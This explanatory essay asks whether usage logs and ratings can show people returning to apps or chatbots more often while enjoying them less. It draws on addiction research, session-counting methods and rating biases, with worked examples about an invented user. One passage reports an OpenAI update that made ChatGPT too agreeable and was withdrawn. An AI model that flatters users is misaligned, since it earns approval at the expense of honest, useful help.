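# When people return to an app or chatbot more often but enjoy it less: what usage data can show

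## Wanting, liking and what usage data record of them

Apps and chatbots automatically record when and how each person uses them. Engineers call this record usage telemetry, and a company can use it to count how often someone comes back. Many companies also occasionally ask users to rate a visit with a thumbs-up, stars or a short survey. The two measures mostly agree because people tend to return to what they enjoy, but sometimes a person opens an app more often each month while giving it the same or lower ratings.

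Addiction researchers see a similar pattern in drug users, whose urge to take a drug can grow while their pleasure from it does not. They call the motivation to seek or continue an activity *wanting* and the pleasure felt during it *liking*. Wanting can be strong even in someone who gets no pleasure from the activity. How closely app and chatbot use resembles this pattern matters in practice, because a company that could detect compulsion in its usage logs could look for it in millions of people at once.

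### Incentive-sensitization theory

For much of the twentieth century, the usual account of addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue in order to escape withdrawal. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, the psychologists Robinson and Berridge (2024) point to cases this account doesn't explain. Nicotine is not strongly pleasurable, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people often relapse months or years after detoxification, when they have no withdrawal left to escape.

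Their alternative goes back to *The neural basis of drug craving* (Robinson and Berridge, 1993) and combines three findings. First, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the mesolimbic dopamine system, a set of brain pathways involved in reward, more reactive in vulnerable people, so the drug releases more dopamine than it used to. Pharmacologists call this growth in a drug's effect sensitization, the opposite of tolerance. Second, the change lasts for months or years after the last dose. Third, dopamine in this system produces wanting rather than pleasure. Together, these findings imply that a susceptible person will want the drug more and more, whether their enjoyment rises or falls.

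The third finding was the hardest to accept because most neuroscientists in the 1980s thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal. If that were true, a sensitized user should enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug, which nobody thought described addiction accurately.

Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks to show that they mean it in a technical sense, distinct from a considered wish. They call it incentive salience, the quality that makes a cue, such as the sight of a cigarette packet, grab attention and draw a person towards it. Someone can sincerely wish to quit smoking and still feel that draw. It comes in bursts, when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines one, and stress or excitement can make a burst stronger.

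The theory requires wanting to grow out of proportion to liking, but liking does not have to fall. A figure in the 1993 paper showed drug pleasure declining, and Robinson and Berridge now accept some of the blame for critics' mistaken belief that the decline was essential. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Anyone looking for the same split in app data therefore has to count flat enjoyment ratings as well as falling ones.

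Repeated exposure to a drug does not sensitize everyone. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted. Many of the rest may never develop much sensitization, and use the drug for ordinary reasons such as company, enjoyment or relief.

The theory was about drugs, so applying it to an app takes an extra step. Robinson and Berridge now think that sensitization can develop in some people without any drug. Brain scans of some compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive pornography use show the same heightened response to the relevant cues. The most striking cases are in Parkinson's disease. Up to 45 percent of patients on treatments that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes grow into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Other patients take far more of their dopamine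 medication than their doctors prescribe. *Compulsive drug use linked to sensitized ventral striatal dopamine transmission* (Evans, Pavese and colleagues, 2006) reports that, in scans of such patients, the amount of dopamine the medication released correlated with how much they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

### Separating the two in rats and in people

Rats cannot report how much they like a food, so experimenters judge it from their facial expressions. A sweet taste makes rats lick their lips, as it does apes and human babies, and a bitter taste makes rats gape. Berridge and colleagues used these expressions to study what happens to pleasure when dopamine is lost. They injected a neurotoxin that destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions that the dopamine pathways supply. The rats never again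 ate, drank or sought any other reward on their own. Yet when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips just as healthy rats do.

Two further checks make it unlikely that the licking was just a reflex. After the rats were trained to avoid the sweet taste, they gaped at it instead, so they could still learn a new dislike. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also increased their lip-licking. In later experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food but did not increase their liking reactions.

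Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards*, ran a human version. They gave 131 healthy volunteers one of three pills: amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors; naltrexone, which blocks the receptors for the brain's own opioids; or a placebo. On each trial, volunteers saw on a screen whether the reward was a sip of chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. They rated how much they wanted it, then squeezed a handgrip, and squeezing harder raised their chance of getting it. After receiving the reward, they rated how much they liked it. Electrodes on the face recorded small movements of the muscles for smiling and frowning.

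Both drugs made people work less hard for food. Average effort was about 80 percent of maximum grip on placebo, 75 on amisulpride and 74 on naltrexone. Effort for touch showed no such drop. Only naltrexone changed people's facial expressions during the reward itself. On placebo, and more weakly on amisulpride, people smiled more at the rewards they liked more, while on naltrexone they smiled less at them. So blocking dopamine with amisulpride reduced effort but largely spared the facial sign of pleasure, as in the rats. The facial result is less certain than the effort result, because it was no longer statistically significant once Korb and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run, though a second, Bayesian analysis supported it.

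Neither drug changed people's ratings of how much they wanted or liked anything. A statistical model that ignored which pill each person had taken predicted the liking ratings better than one that included it. The drugs did change how hard people worked, and apparently how they smiled, but a company that had only the ratings would not have detected these changes.

Other human studies have had mixed results. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes experiments in which dopamine surges triggered by amphetamine or the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA correlated with people's ratings of wanting more of the drug, but only weakly with their ratings of liking it. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* found no significant effect of amisulpride on wanting or of naltrexone on liking. Wanting and liking separate much more clearly in rats than in people, and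 people's self-reports are the least predictable measure.

### What a service's records hold

A service can record its users' behaviour, their answers to some questions and sometimes their later judgement of the experience, but it can't read their faces or measure their grip. Berridge and Aldridge borrow distinctions from the economic psychology of Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin that help sort these data. Decision utility is how strongly an outcome drives a person to choose it, experienced utility is how good it feels at the time, predicted utility is how good the person expects it to be, and remembered utility is how good it seems afterwards.

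Return frequency and checking are closest to decision utility, and so to wanting. Return frequency is how often a person starts a new session in a given period, where a session is a stretch of use that ends after a set period of inactivity. Checking is the habit of opening an app briefly and repeatedly, often with no task in mind. An in-the-moment rating, which a person gives during a session or just after it, is closest to experienced utility, and so to liking. A regret report is a later statement that the person wishes they had not used the service, or had used it less. It draws on remembered utility but also reflects what the person lost or gave up by spending the time, so someone can regret an evening they enjoyed from start to finish. Predicted utility usually goes unrecorded, because few services ask people beforehand how much they expect to enjoy themselves.

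A log of how often people return to an app or chatbot can reveal a preference that they would deny if asked. Robinson and Berridge recount an experiment by Fischman in which cocaine users could press one of two buttons. On one day, the choice was between saline and a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but the record of their presses showed that they had kept choosing the cocaine.

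None of these records measures the brain process itself. Incentive salience is a reaction to cues in a particular neural system, and it is only one of many possible causes of a return. A person may open a chatbot because a deadline is close, because a notification arrived, because they feel low, or out of habit. Robinson and Berridge repeat an old story about a psychologist who was recommending apples to a caller as a way to avoid smoking when the caller pointed out that the psychologist was smoking. He had lit the cigarette without noticing and with no apparent strong desire. A log of his smoking would have recorded that cigarette in the same way as one he craved.

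Ratings have the corresponding weakness, because they record only what people report about their pleasure. Korb and colleagues' volunteers gave the same reports whether or not a drug had interfered with the underlying systems. Their liking ratings also drifted down during the experiment as the rewards were repeated, on placebo as much as on the drugs, so repetition alone can lower a rating.

### Divergence

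If the brain process is out of reach, the pattern in the records can at least have an exact definition. Take one person and two series of numbers: the sessions they start each week, and the average rating they give that week. Fit a straight line to each series. The slope of a line is

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t is the number of the week, y is that week's value, and the bars mark averages over the whole period. Divergence means that the slope for return frequency is above zero while the slope for ratings is at or below it. Real slopes are almost never exactly zero, so an analyst has to decide in advance how small a change counts as flat. Rising and falling trends combine in four ways, and the table puts flat trends with the falling ones.

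| | Ratings rising | Ratings flat or falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns rising** | The person comes more often and enjoys it more | Divergence: the person comes more often and enjoys it no more, or less |
| **Returns flat or falling** | The person comes no more often, or less, and enjoys the visits more | The person is losing interest, or has settled into a routine |

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) sorted people in a four-week chatbot trial into the same four groups. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of each week's conversations, not by return frequency.

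The definition applies to one person at a time because a service's totals can show a pattern that none of its users follow. Suppose that half of the users come much more often and enjoy the service slightly more, while the other half come a little less often and enjoy it far less. Total returns will go up and average ratings will go down, even though no user is both returning more often and enjoying the service less.

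Dana is an invented user who starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings. After every session she rates her enjoyment on a slider from 0 to 100, which most real users would not do.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions started | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Average rating | 88 | 90 | 84 | 82 | 84 | 76 | 74 | 70 |

The average week number is 4.5, and the bottom half of the formula comes to 42. For sessions, the top half comes to 70, so the slope is about 1.7 more sessions each week. For ratings, the top half is −114, so the slope is about −2.7 points a week. That would count as a fall even if the analyst had decided beforehand to treat any slope within half a point of zero as flat, so Dana's sessions and ratings have diverged.

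What has happened to her is much less clear. Perhaps the conversations have gone stale and she keeps opening the app anyway, which would resemble addiction. Or she may still have her five good evening conversations a week and still rate them at 88, but in week eight she also started 13 other sessions. If those average 63, the average for the week is 70. They might be quick questions at work, useful and a bit dull. In that case she likes the evening conversations as much as before, and the average has fallen because she added sessions she enjoys less. The weekly figures are the same in both cases.

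Wanting and liking can also diverge for reasons that have little to do with compulsion, such as disappointment. In one of the experiments in *Lusting while loathing* (2010), people who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than the winners were, but were more likely to trade it away once they got it. A chatbot that keeps almost giving someone the answer they need could conceivably have a similar effect.

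Compulsion, as Robinson and Berridge use the word, is more than a gap between wanting and liking. It is an urge so intense that a person may resist it many times and still eventually give in, often despite dire consequences and a sincere desire to stop. Dana's table doesn't record consequences or attempts to stop. If the service asked her in week nine whether she wished she had used it less and she said yes, she would fit that description more closely, but many people say the same about television.

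It is an open question whether divergence between use and enjoyment is a fair sign of compulsive use or just a common pattern in usage records. The pattern is useful in practice only if the chatbot, or the company that runs it, can use it to identify people who are in trouble without also flagging many who, like Dana, are fine.

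## Measuring how often people come back

To look for divergence between use and enjoyment, an analyst first needs to know how often someone returns, but a raw log lists only events and their times. The chat histories that 36 American undergraduates donated for *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) are a typical example. Each row holds a user identifier, a conversation title and identifier, a timestamp, the student's text and the chatbot's reply. The rows don't mark where a visit began or ended, so the analyst has to work that out from the time gaps between them.

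### From timestamps to sessions

Analysts usually choose an inactivity cut-off and count a new session after any longer gap. The table applies two cut-offs to an invented day of messages from Dana to her chatbot.

| Message sent | Minutes since the last one | Session number, 5-minute cut-off | Session number, 30-minute cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 08:12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 08:20 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
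| 12:31 | 251 | 3 | 2 |
| 12:33 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 12:52 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| 21:00 | 488 | 5 | 3 |
| 21:04 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 21:11 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 21:15 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 21:40 | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| 23:50 | 130 | 8 | 4 |

Dana's day contains eight sessions with the 5-minute cut-off and four with the 30-minute cut-off. The 5-minute cut-off probably splits some single visits, since Dana may have spent the seven minutes after 21:04 reading a long reply. The 30-minute cut-off may combine separate visits. If she closed the app at 12:33 and opened it again at 12:52 with an unrelated question, it would miss that return.

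Web analysts most often use a cut-off of 30 minutes of inactivity to separate sessions, though there is no strong reason for that number. Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014), in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*, trace it to a 1995 study of web browsing by Catledge and Pitkow, who took the average gap between events, 9.3 minutes, and added one and a half standard deviations to get 25.5 minutes, which later analysts rounded up. *What's in a Session* (2010) reports no sign of a natural cut-off in web traffic, since the number and length of sessions changed steadily as the cut-off changed.

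Halfaker and colleagues think there is usually a natural cut-off between pauses within a visit and gaps between visits. They plotted the gaps between each user's actions on a logarithmic scale, using records from Wikipedia, AOL search, an online game and several other services. Most of the plots had two humps, one at around a minute and one at around a day, with a valley at about an hour. They set the cut-off at the point where a gap was equally likely to belong to either hump. This was 14 minutes for League of Legends games, 29 for Wikipedia's phone app, 115 for AOL searches and 335 for questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. An hour is a reasonable default, but a company would do better to plot its own data.

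*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) applies a one-hour cut-off to ChatGPT use on American household computers. A 15-minute cut-off would have given 9.8 percent more sessions and a two-hour one 4.4 percent fewer. These differences are small partly because each session belongs to a single conversation. Someone who opens three chats in ten minutes starts three sessions under any cut-off. A company that pooled all of a person's activity would count one session, so "sessions per user" at two companies may not be comparable.

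The choice of cut-off matters less for one person's trend, as long as it stays the same, but even a fixed cut-off can mislead. Suppose Dana starts chatting while she cooks and leaves longer pauses between messages. A 5-minute cut-off would split one evening's conversation into six sessions, and she would seem to be returning more often. An analyst can guard against this by checking that the slope stays positive under several cut-offs.

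The other measures are easy to compute from sessions. Sessions per day is the most sensitive. The gap between sessions shows whether visits are bunching together. The median gap is a better summary than the mean, because a single holiday can distort the mean. Days active per month is the coarsest, because a day with one session counts the same as a day with forty.

A service's total sessions can also rise mainly because more people start using it. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* reports that ChatGPT sessions per household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. About 65 percent of that growth came from more households using ChatGPT, and 15 percent came from households using it more often. The rest came from the two combined.

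### Counting returns to a chatbot

Many people use a chatbot on a phone, a work laptop and a home computer. The company can combine the records from these devices if the person logs in on all of them, but outside researchers often see only one device. Even the company loses track of people who log out. In the household data for July 2025, about one in seven recorded ChatGPT messages came from someone who was not logged in. If such a person starts logging in, their recorded use will jump even if they use the chatbot no more than before.

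When a family of four shares one account, the usage data looks like that of a single heavy user with wide interests who is active at all hours. If a teenager who dislikes the chatbot starts using the account, sessions go up and the average rating goes down, even though no one in the family has started using it more while enjoying it less.

Software agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can distort the count in either direction. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes an agent that can book a doctor's appointment or summarize an inbox while the user is away from the app. One long job might replace ten visits, while a job that runs every morning adds a daily event even if the user does nothing. Halfaker and colleagues found a spike of gaps between events lasting exactly 18 minutes in Wikipedia's mobile records, attributed it to a few users who were probably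 automated, and removed them. Agents that work at irregular times would be harder to detect from timing alone, so a company should label agent activity when it happens and count only the events that a person started.

When someone leaves a chat open all day, the browser may reload the page or send requests in the background, and a careless analyst will count these as returns. The household study separated page loads from background requests for this reason. Someone can also glance at an open chat forty times without typing, and none of those glances will appear in a log of messages. To count them, the company would have to record each time the window came to the front of the screen.

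### Checking and other suspicious patterns

A raw count of sessions can't distinguish a busy user from a compulsive one, so researchers have looked at more detailed patterns of use. Facebook's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) states that there is no agreement in industry or academia on how to measure problematic use.

Researchers have studied checking for longer than the other patterns. In *Habits make smartphone use more pervasive* (2011), Oulasvirta, Rattenbury and colleagues logged 136 smartphone users and 160 laptop users, most for about seven weeks. They counted a session as a likely check if it lasted under 30 seconds, began at least 10 minutes after the previous session, and was spent mostly on apps that offer quick rewards, such as messages or news. Phone users averaged 3.39 likely checks a day and laptop users 0.39. The rule misses checks made within 10 minutes of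 the previous session, so the true numbers were probably higher.

The same researchers reanalysed a small field experiment in which they had added live information, such as friends' locations, to the phone's contact book. People formed habits of checking the new information, which suggests that a quick reward helps to form such habits. Checking was also common in a separate diary study of 12 new smartphone users, but they described their repetitive use as a slight annoyance at worst and didn't regard it as an addiction.

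Re-opening an app within minutes of closing it can be a harmless habit. *Contrasting Perspectives on Engagement Across Three Digital Behavior Change Interventions* (2026) reports that in Habito, an app that tracks physical activity, 29 percent of sessions began less than five minutes after the previous one. Between 60 and 70 percent of sessions were glances, with a median length of five seconds, in which people checked how far they had walked. Measuring these quick returns requires records of when the app opens and closes, because a 30-minute cut-off merges each return into the session before it.

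Very short visits can reflect the device as much as the person. *Quantifying Sources and Types*, a study of smartwatch logs, found that half of sessions lasted less than five seconds. *Beyond Self-Report* (Andrews, Ellis and colleagues, 2015) found that 55 percent of phone uses lasted under 30 seconds, and that people in the laboratory took about eight seconds to unlock the phone and read a short message. Few useful exchanges with a chatbot are that short, so a very short visit to one may be more informative, though the person may only be checking whether a long task has finished.

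Late-night use has better evidence behind it. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) matched a survey of 20,000 Facebook users to records of their activity. People who said Facebook was harming their lives and that they lacked control over their use spent more time on it, and a greater share of their sessions were late at night. They were also more likely to respond to notifications and to have deactivated their accounts. These are differences between groups, though, and a particular person may be up late because of a night shift or a baby.

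Returning soon after deciding to stop comes closest to what Robinson and Berridge mean by compulsion. To measure it, the service needs a record of the decision. *MindShift* (2023), a study of an app that uses a language model to help people cut down on their phone use, counted attempts to open apps that the users had restricted. HabitLab, a browser extension, asks people to choose websites they want to spend less time on, so any later visit to one of those sites goes against a stated wish. But *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) found that HabitLab's users made their own regimes weaker over time while expecting to make them stricter again soon. It's hard to tell from the log alone whether someone who relaxes a limit has given in or has decided that the limit was unnecessary.

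It also seems natural to separate openings that people start themselves from those that follow a notification. Heitmayer did this with video in *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*. Thirty-seven people in their twenties wore small cameras at eye level during ordinary life, then watched the footage with a researcher and explained what they had been doing. They had started 89 percent of the 1,130 phone interactions themselves. On average, about five minutes passed between interactions. This interval varied little between home, work and other places, although the length of the interactions did vary.

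A self-started opening may not come from an inner urge. One participant turned off notifications for many apps and then checked them more often, in case something had arrived. Others described friends who got angry at slow replies. The log would record all of these openings as self-started, even though other people's expectations prompted them. Separating self-started openings from those prompted by notifications is even less useful for a chatbot that rarely sends notifications, since nearly every opening will be self-started whatever the reason.

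### How well people know their own use

Asking people how often they come back would be an unreliable substitute for good logs. Andrews and colleagues logged 23 people's phone use for two weeks. The participants used their phones an average of 85 times a day but guessed 37. The correlation between logged and guessed uses was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People estimated their total time better, with a correlation of 0.47.

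Larger studies have also found that self-estimates are poor measures of actual use. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons of logged and self-reported media use and found a correlation of 0.38, so the estimates accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in the logs. A researcher couldn't fix the estimates with a standard correction, because the errors ran in both directions. Of 49 comparisons of averages, 23 were overestimates, 23 were underestimates and three fell within 5 percent of the logged figure.

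People are also unsure how habitual their use is. *Quantifying digital habits* (2025) compared questionnaires from 6,816 people with six weeks of tracking on six major platforms. Scores on a standard habit scale correlated only 0.28 to 0.32 with actual use. A person's past sessions and hours predicted their future use at least 64 percent better than the scale did.

Logs are clearly better for counting returns, but that doesn't make them good measures of problematic use. Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between logged use and questionnaires about problematic use. Either heavy use and problematic use are largely different things, or the questionnaires are poor, or both. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, the researcher Ian Anderson reports that nearly 20 percent of participants in a study felt addicted to Instagram, while under 2.5 percent met the criteria for being at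 risk on a clinical scale. Anderson thinks most of those who felt addicted would do better to call their use a habit.

Daily visits have no obvious threshold for concern. *Duration, frequency, and time distortion* tracked adolescents for 45 days and found an average of 57 screen activations a day, but individuals ranged from 7 to 222. This is another reason to compare people with their own past rather than with each other.

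### Four reasons to return

People return to a service because it is useful, out of habit, because they feel a pull towards it (wanting), or because of an outside demand, such as a boss, a deadline, a friend who expects replies or a study they have joined. In the study behind *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers told participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, so their daily returns are weak evidence of whether they found it useful or compelling. Use far beyond that minimum, which was rare, is more informative.

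One visit can have several of these causes, and a log can only make some of them more likely than others.

| Pattern in the log | Most likely cause | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Visits stop at weekends and on holidays | Outside demands | A habit tied to the office |
| Each visit has a specific task and ends when it is done | Usefulness | Outside demands |
| Visits follow the same event every day, such as getting into bed | Habit | Wanting set off by the same cue |
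| Many brief visits with no message sent | Habit | Wanting, or waiting for a task to finish |
| Visits continue after the person sets a limit | Wanting | Habit, a change of mind, or an urgent need |

The content of a chatbot session is better evidence of its usefulness than its timing. The household study of ChatGPT had no access to messages, so it used the websites people visited in the 15 minutes before and after a session as a clue to their task, but many sessions had no usable browsing data in that window. A chatbot company can usually see the request. A request to fix an error in a spreadsheet is good evidence of usefulness, though it doesn't show whether the user or the user's boss cared about the spreadsheet.

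Session length adds a little information to return counts. *Differential Effects of Short- and Long-Term Negative Affect on Smartphone Usage* cites earlier arguments that time spent on a phone reflects deliberate investment, while how often people pick it up depends more on habit and outside demands. If so, a rise in return frequency is weaker evidence of wanting than it first appears.

Habit and wanting are the hardest to separate. Oulasvirta and colleagues define a habit as an automatic behaviour that a cue triggers, but a cue can also trigger a burst of wanting. Someone who opens a chatbot every night on getting into bed could be acting out of habit or wanting, and neither the regularity nor the speed of the behaviour shows which.

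A test of effort, like Korb and colleagues' handgrip test, might settle whether someone returns out of habit or because of a strong urge. A service could add a short delay or an extra tap before the app opens. A person acting from habit would often notice and give up, while one with a strong urge would continue. *MindShift* offers some indirect support, since its interventions significantly reduced habitual visits but not the total number of attempts to open restricted apps. Someone who badly needs an answer will also continue, so interpreting the test requires some knowledge of the task.

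### OpenAI's case that return shows usefulness

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

There is a good argument for measuring how often people return. A company can increase the time people spend just by making its chatbot slow or talkative, but people who return have left, done other things and chosen the chatbot again over its rivals. By then they may know whether its advice worked, which they couldn't have known when they rated it. OpenAI had seen ratings mislead earlier in 2025, when it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. It said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. People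 may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, but they are less likely to keep coming back for months if the advice keeps failing.

Counting daily users rather than visits also helps OpenAI's case. Dana counts as a daily user whether she opens the app once a day or eighteen times, so a company that aims for daily return gains nothing from the other seventeen visits. And if most people, though not all, return mainly because ChatGPT helps them, a rise in returns across hundreds of millions of users is decent evidence that it has become more helpful.

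Designers of recommender systems have also assumed that satisfied users come back more often. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed rewarding a system for shorter gaps between visits.

The argument depends on usefulness outweighing the other reasons people return, and on those reasons not growing faster than usefulness does. People may also return out of a habit that has outlasted its benefit, because their employer requires them to use a chatbot they dislike, or to try again after a bad answer. These reasons may matter little for the average user, but the assumption fails for someone who has come to want the chatbot more than they enjoy it. That person would appear in OpenAI's figures as a satisfied daily user. To find out how common such people are, OpenAI would also have to ask its frequent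 users how much they enjoy their visits and whether they regret them.

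## Measuring enjoyment and regret

Enjoyment is harder to measure than visits. A log includes everyone who opens the app, but only some people answer when asked whether they enjoyed a visit, and their answers depend on the timing and wording of the question.

### The instruments

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons cost a company almost nothing. Users can press them at any point, but many never do. Because there are only two possible answers, someone who found a conversation adequate gives the same thumbs-up as someone who loved it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed feedback on Anthropic's chatbot Claude in which each rating applied to a whole conversation, so they couldn't tell which reply had prompted it. Some users don't know that such buttons exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found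 that 44 percent of their participants had never noticed YouTube's "Not interested" button. The button worked well in tests with simulated users, where pressing it removed 88 percent of the unwanted recommendations on average.

Star ratings usually come from people who have finished something, such as a film, and want to give an opinion of it. They rate the film rather than the session in which they watched it, so a viewer can give a film five stars and still regret staying up until three in the morning to watch it. App store ratings are even coarser because they cover the whole app, and someone who leaves a rating in their first week may never update it.

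With a post-session scale, people rate a single visit as soon as it ends. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, gave 21 people, mostly undergraduates who used social media for at least an hour or two a day, an Android app that sent a short survey when they closed Instagram, YouTube or one of ten other apps. For a week, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they regretted the session, how meaningful it was, and whether it had lasted longer than they intended. This method misses visits after which people ignore the survey. The study may also have missed some compulsive checking, because the survey app avoided pestering people by holding back surveys when they left the same app several times in quick succession.

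Researchers can also question people at sampled moments during the day. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) did this with 17 adults for a week. The study's software never picked a phone session within 10 minutes of the last one picked. After that, the chance of picking a session rose with time, reaching 100 percent at two hours. The software also skipped any app that stayed open for five seconds or less. The answers therefore cover the day evenly, but someone who picks up the phone 80 times gives only a few more answers than someone who picks it up 20 times. If Dana adds 13 quick visits a week to her five evening conversations, most of the new visits may go unrated.

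A retrospective survey covers the past month or year. Only people who open the emailed survey answer it, so it misses most of those who have already quit. It also relies on memory, and people have trouble recalling even how often they use their phones. But it can cover consequences that people couldn't have reported on the day they used the app, as Cheng and colleagues' survey of Facebook users did.

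Regret reports can use any of these schedules, and researchers disagree about the best one. Guo and colleagues waited until eight in the evening, then showed people screenshots of each session and asked how strongly they agreed that they regretted it. They reasoned that regret means comparing what you did with what you could have done instead, which takes some reflection. Ahmed and colleagues asked straight away and found no sign that answers given later within the first hour reported more or less regret. But an hour may be too short to show a change, since someone who talks to a chatbot until two in the morning may not regret it until the alarm goes off at seven.

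### How ratings can create or hide a trend

A company's average rating may fall because different people are answering. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), a crowdsourced study of YouTube's recommendations, recruited 37,380 people to install a browser extension for reporting videos they regretted watching. According to the study's online summary, all 3,362 reports came from 1,662 of these volunteers, or about 4 percent. When so few people answer, a small change in who they are can move the average more than a real change in enjoyment. Very active raters can also distort the average. One of Ahmed and colleagues' 21 participants supplied 17 percent of the sessions, so the researchers tested their predictions on each person separately and then averaged the results.

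Improvements to a service can also change who gives feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that a growing share of the Claude conversations that users rated thumbs up or down involved vulnerable users or risky advice. One possible explanation they suggest is that people had fewer basic mistakes to complain about, so more of the feedback came from personal conversations. A person can also change which conversations they rate. If Dana once rated every conversation and now rates only the ones that annoy her, her average rating will fall even though she enjoys the chatbot as much as ever.

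Scores near the top of the scale cause a different problem. If someone who already gives the maximum five stars comes to enjoy the service more and use it more, their returns go up while their rating stays flat, which meets the definition of divergence. A ceiling can also hide a real decline, because a user who goes from delighted to satisfied may press thumbs-up both times. Dana's 0-to-100 slider leaves more room for ratings to rise, but very little for someone who starts at 98.

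Ratings can also fall because people's standards rise. Someone who was astonished in January that a chatbot could plan a holiday may find it ordinary by June, especially if they have tried a better one in between. They may then give a lower rating to a conversation that was just as pleasant. A company could check for this by occasionally asking people to rate the same saved conversation again. If they once gave it 90 and now give it 75, their standards have probably risen.

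Novelty is harder to deal with, because when it wears off people really do enjoy the service less. Liking fell with repetition alone in Korb and colleagues' experiment, and ratings also fell during Kirk and colleagues' four-week chatbot trial. A decline caused by fading novelty should be steepest at the start and then level off. An analyst could leave out each person's first few weeks and check whether the slope is still negative, though this discards much of the data on new users.

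When unhappy users leave, the average rating from those who remain can overstate how much people have enjoyed a service. Suppose a service has 100 users. Half always rate it 80, while the other half start at 60 and rate it lower each month, and most of that second half leave.

| Month | Content users | Unhappy users | Average among those who remain | Average if everyone had stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
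| 1 | 50, rating 80 | 50, rating 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 50, rating 80 | 25, rating 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 3 | 50, rating 80 | 5, rating 40 | 76 | 60 |

The company sees its average rise from 70 to 76, although nobody likes the service more than before and half of the original users like it much less. If the unhappy users also visited less often than the others, visits per person would rise too, and the service would appear to be doing very well while it was driving people away.

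Following each person separately removes this effect from the averages, but it doesn't recover the ratings of people who have left. It also fails with people who keep using a service after they stop rating it. Someone who opens a chatbot 20 times a day and no longer enjoys it has little reason to fill in surveys, so the company would have a complete record of that person's visits but no ratings to compare them with. A company that reports ratings should therefore also report how many of its frequent users still give them.

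### Enjoyment, helpfulness and endorsement

Even an accurate rating can measure the wrong thing. A person can enjoy a visit, find it helpful, or endorse it on reflection, meaning that they are glad to have spent the time that way, and these judgments often differ. Two hours with a chatbot on a tax return might be helpful and worth doing without being fun. An evening of interactive fiction might be fun but of no practical help, and the user might be glad of it on a Saturday but regret it the night before an exam. Answers to "Was this response helpful?" and "Did you enjoy this?" can therefore show opposite trends for the same person.

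Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, built a simple model of how choices and ratings come apart. Each thing a person could do has two values: enrichment, which is what they really want from their time, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. A person picks the option with the highest choice score,

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

where c is a number between 0 and 1. Their rating depends on a similar score with a different weight, f, in place of c. Anwar and colleagues assume that f is larger than c, because people usually think harder when they judge something than when they choose it.

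Suppose that a man has c = 0.3 and f = 0.8, and that his evening offers these options, with invented values:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Short clips | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Going to bed | 7 | 3 | 4.2 | – |

Suppose an app offers a user only a documentary. Most evenings he is tired and narrowly prefers to go to bed. On the rare evenings when he isn't tired, he watches it and rates it highly. Once the app offers clips, he watches them every night and rates them much lower. His use rises and his ratings fall, although he hasn't changed. In the incentive-sensitization account, by contrast, the person changes while the drug stays the same. An analyst who finds use rising while ratings fall should therefore check whether the service has changed before drawing conclusions about the user.

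The assumption that f is larger than c is plausible, but Anwar and colleagues didn't measure it. They also allow temptation to influence the rating, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the person would endorse the visit.

### What people regret about phone and video use

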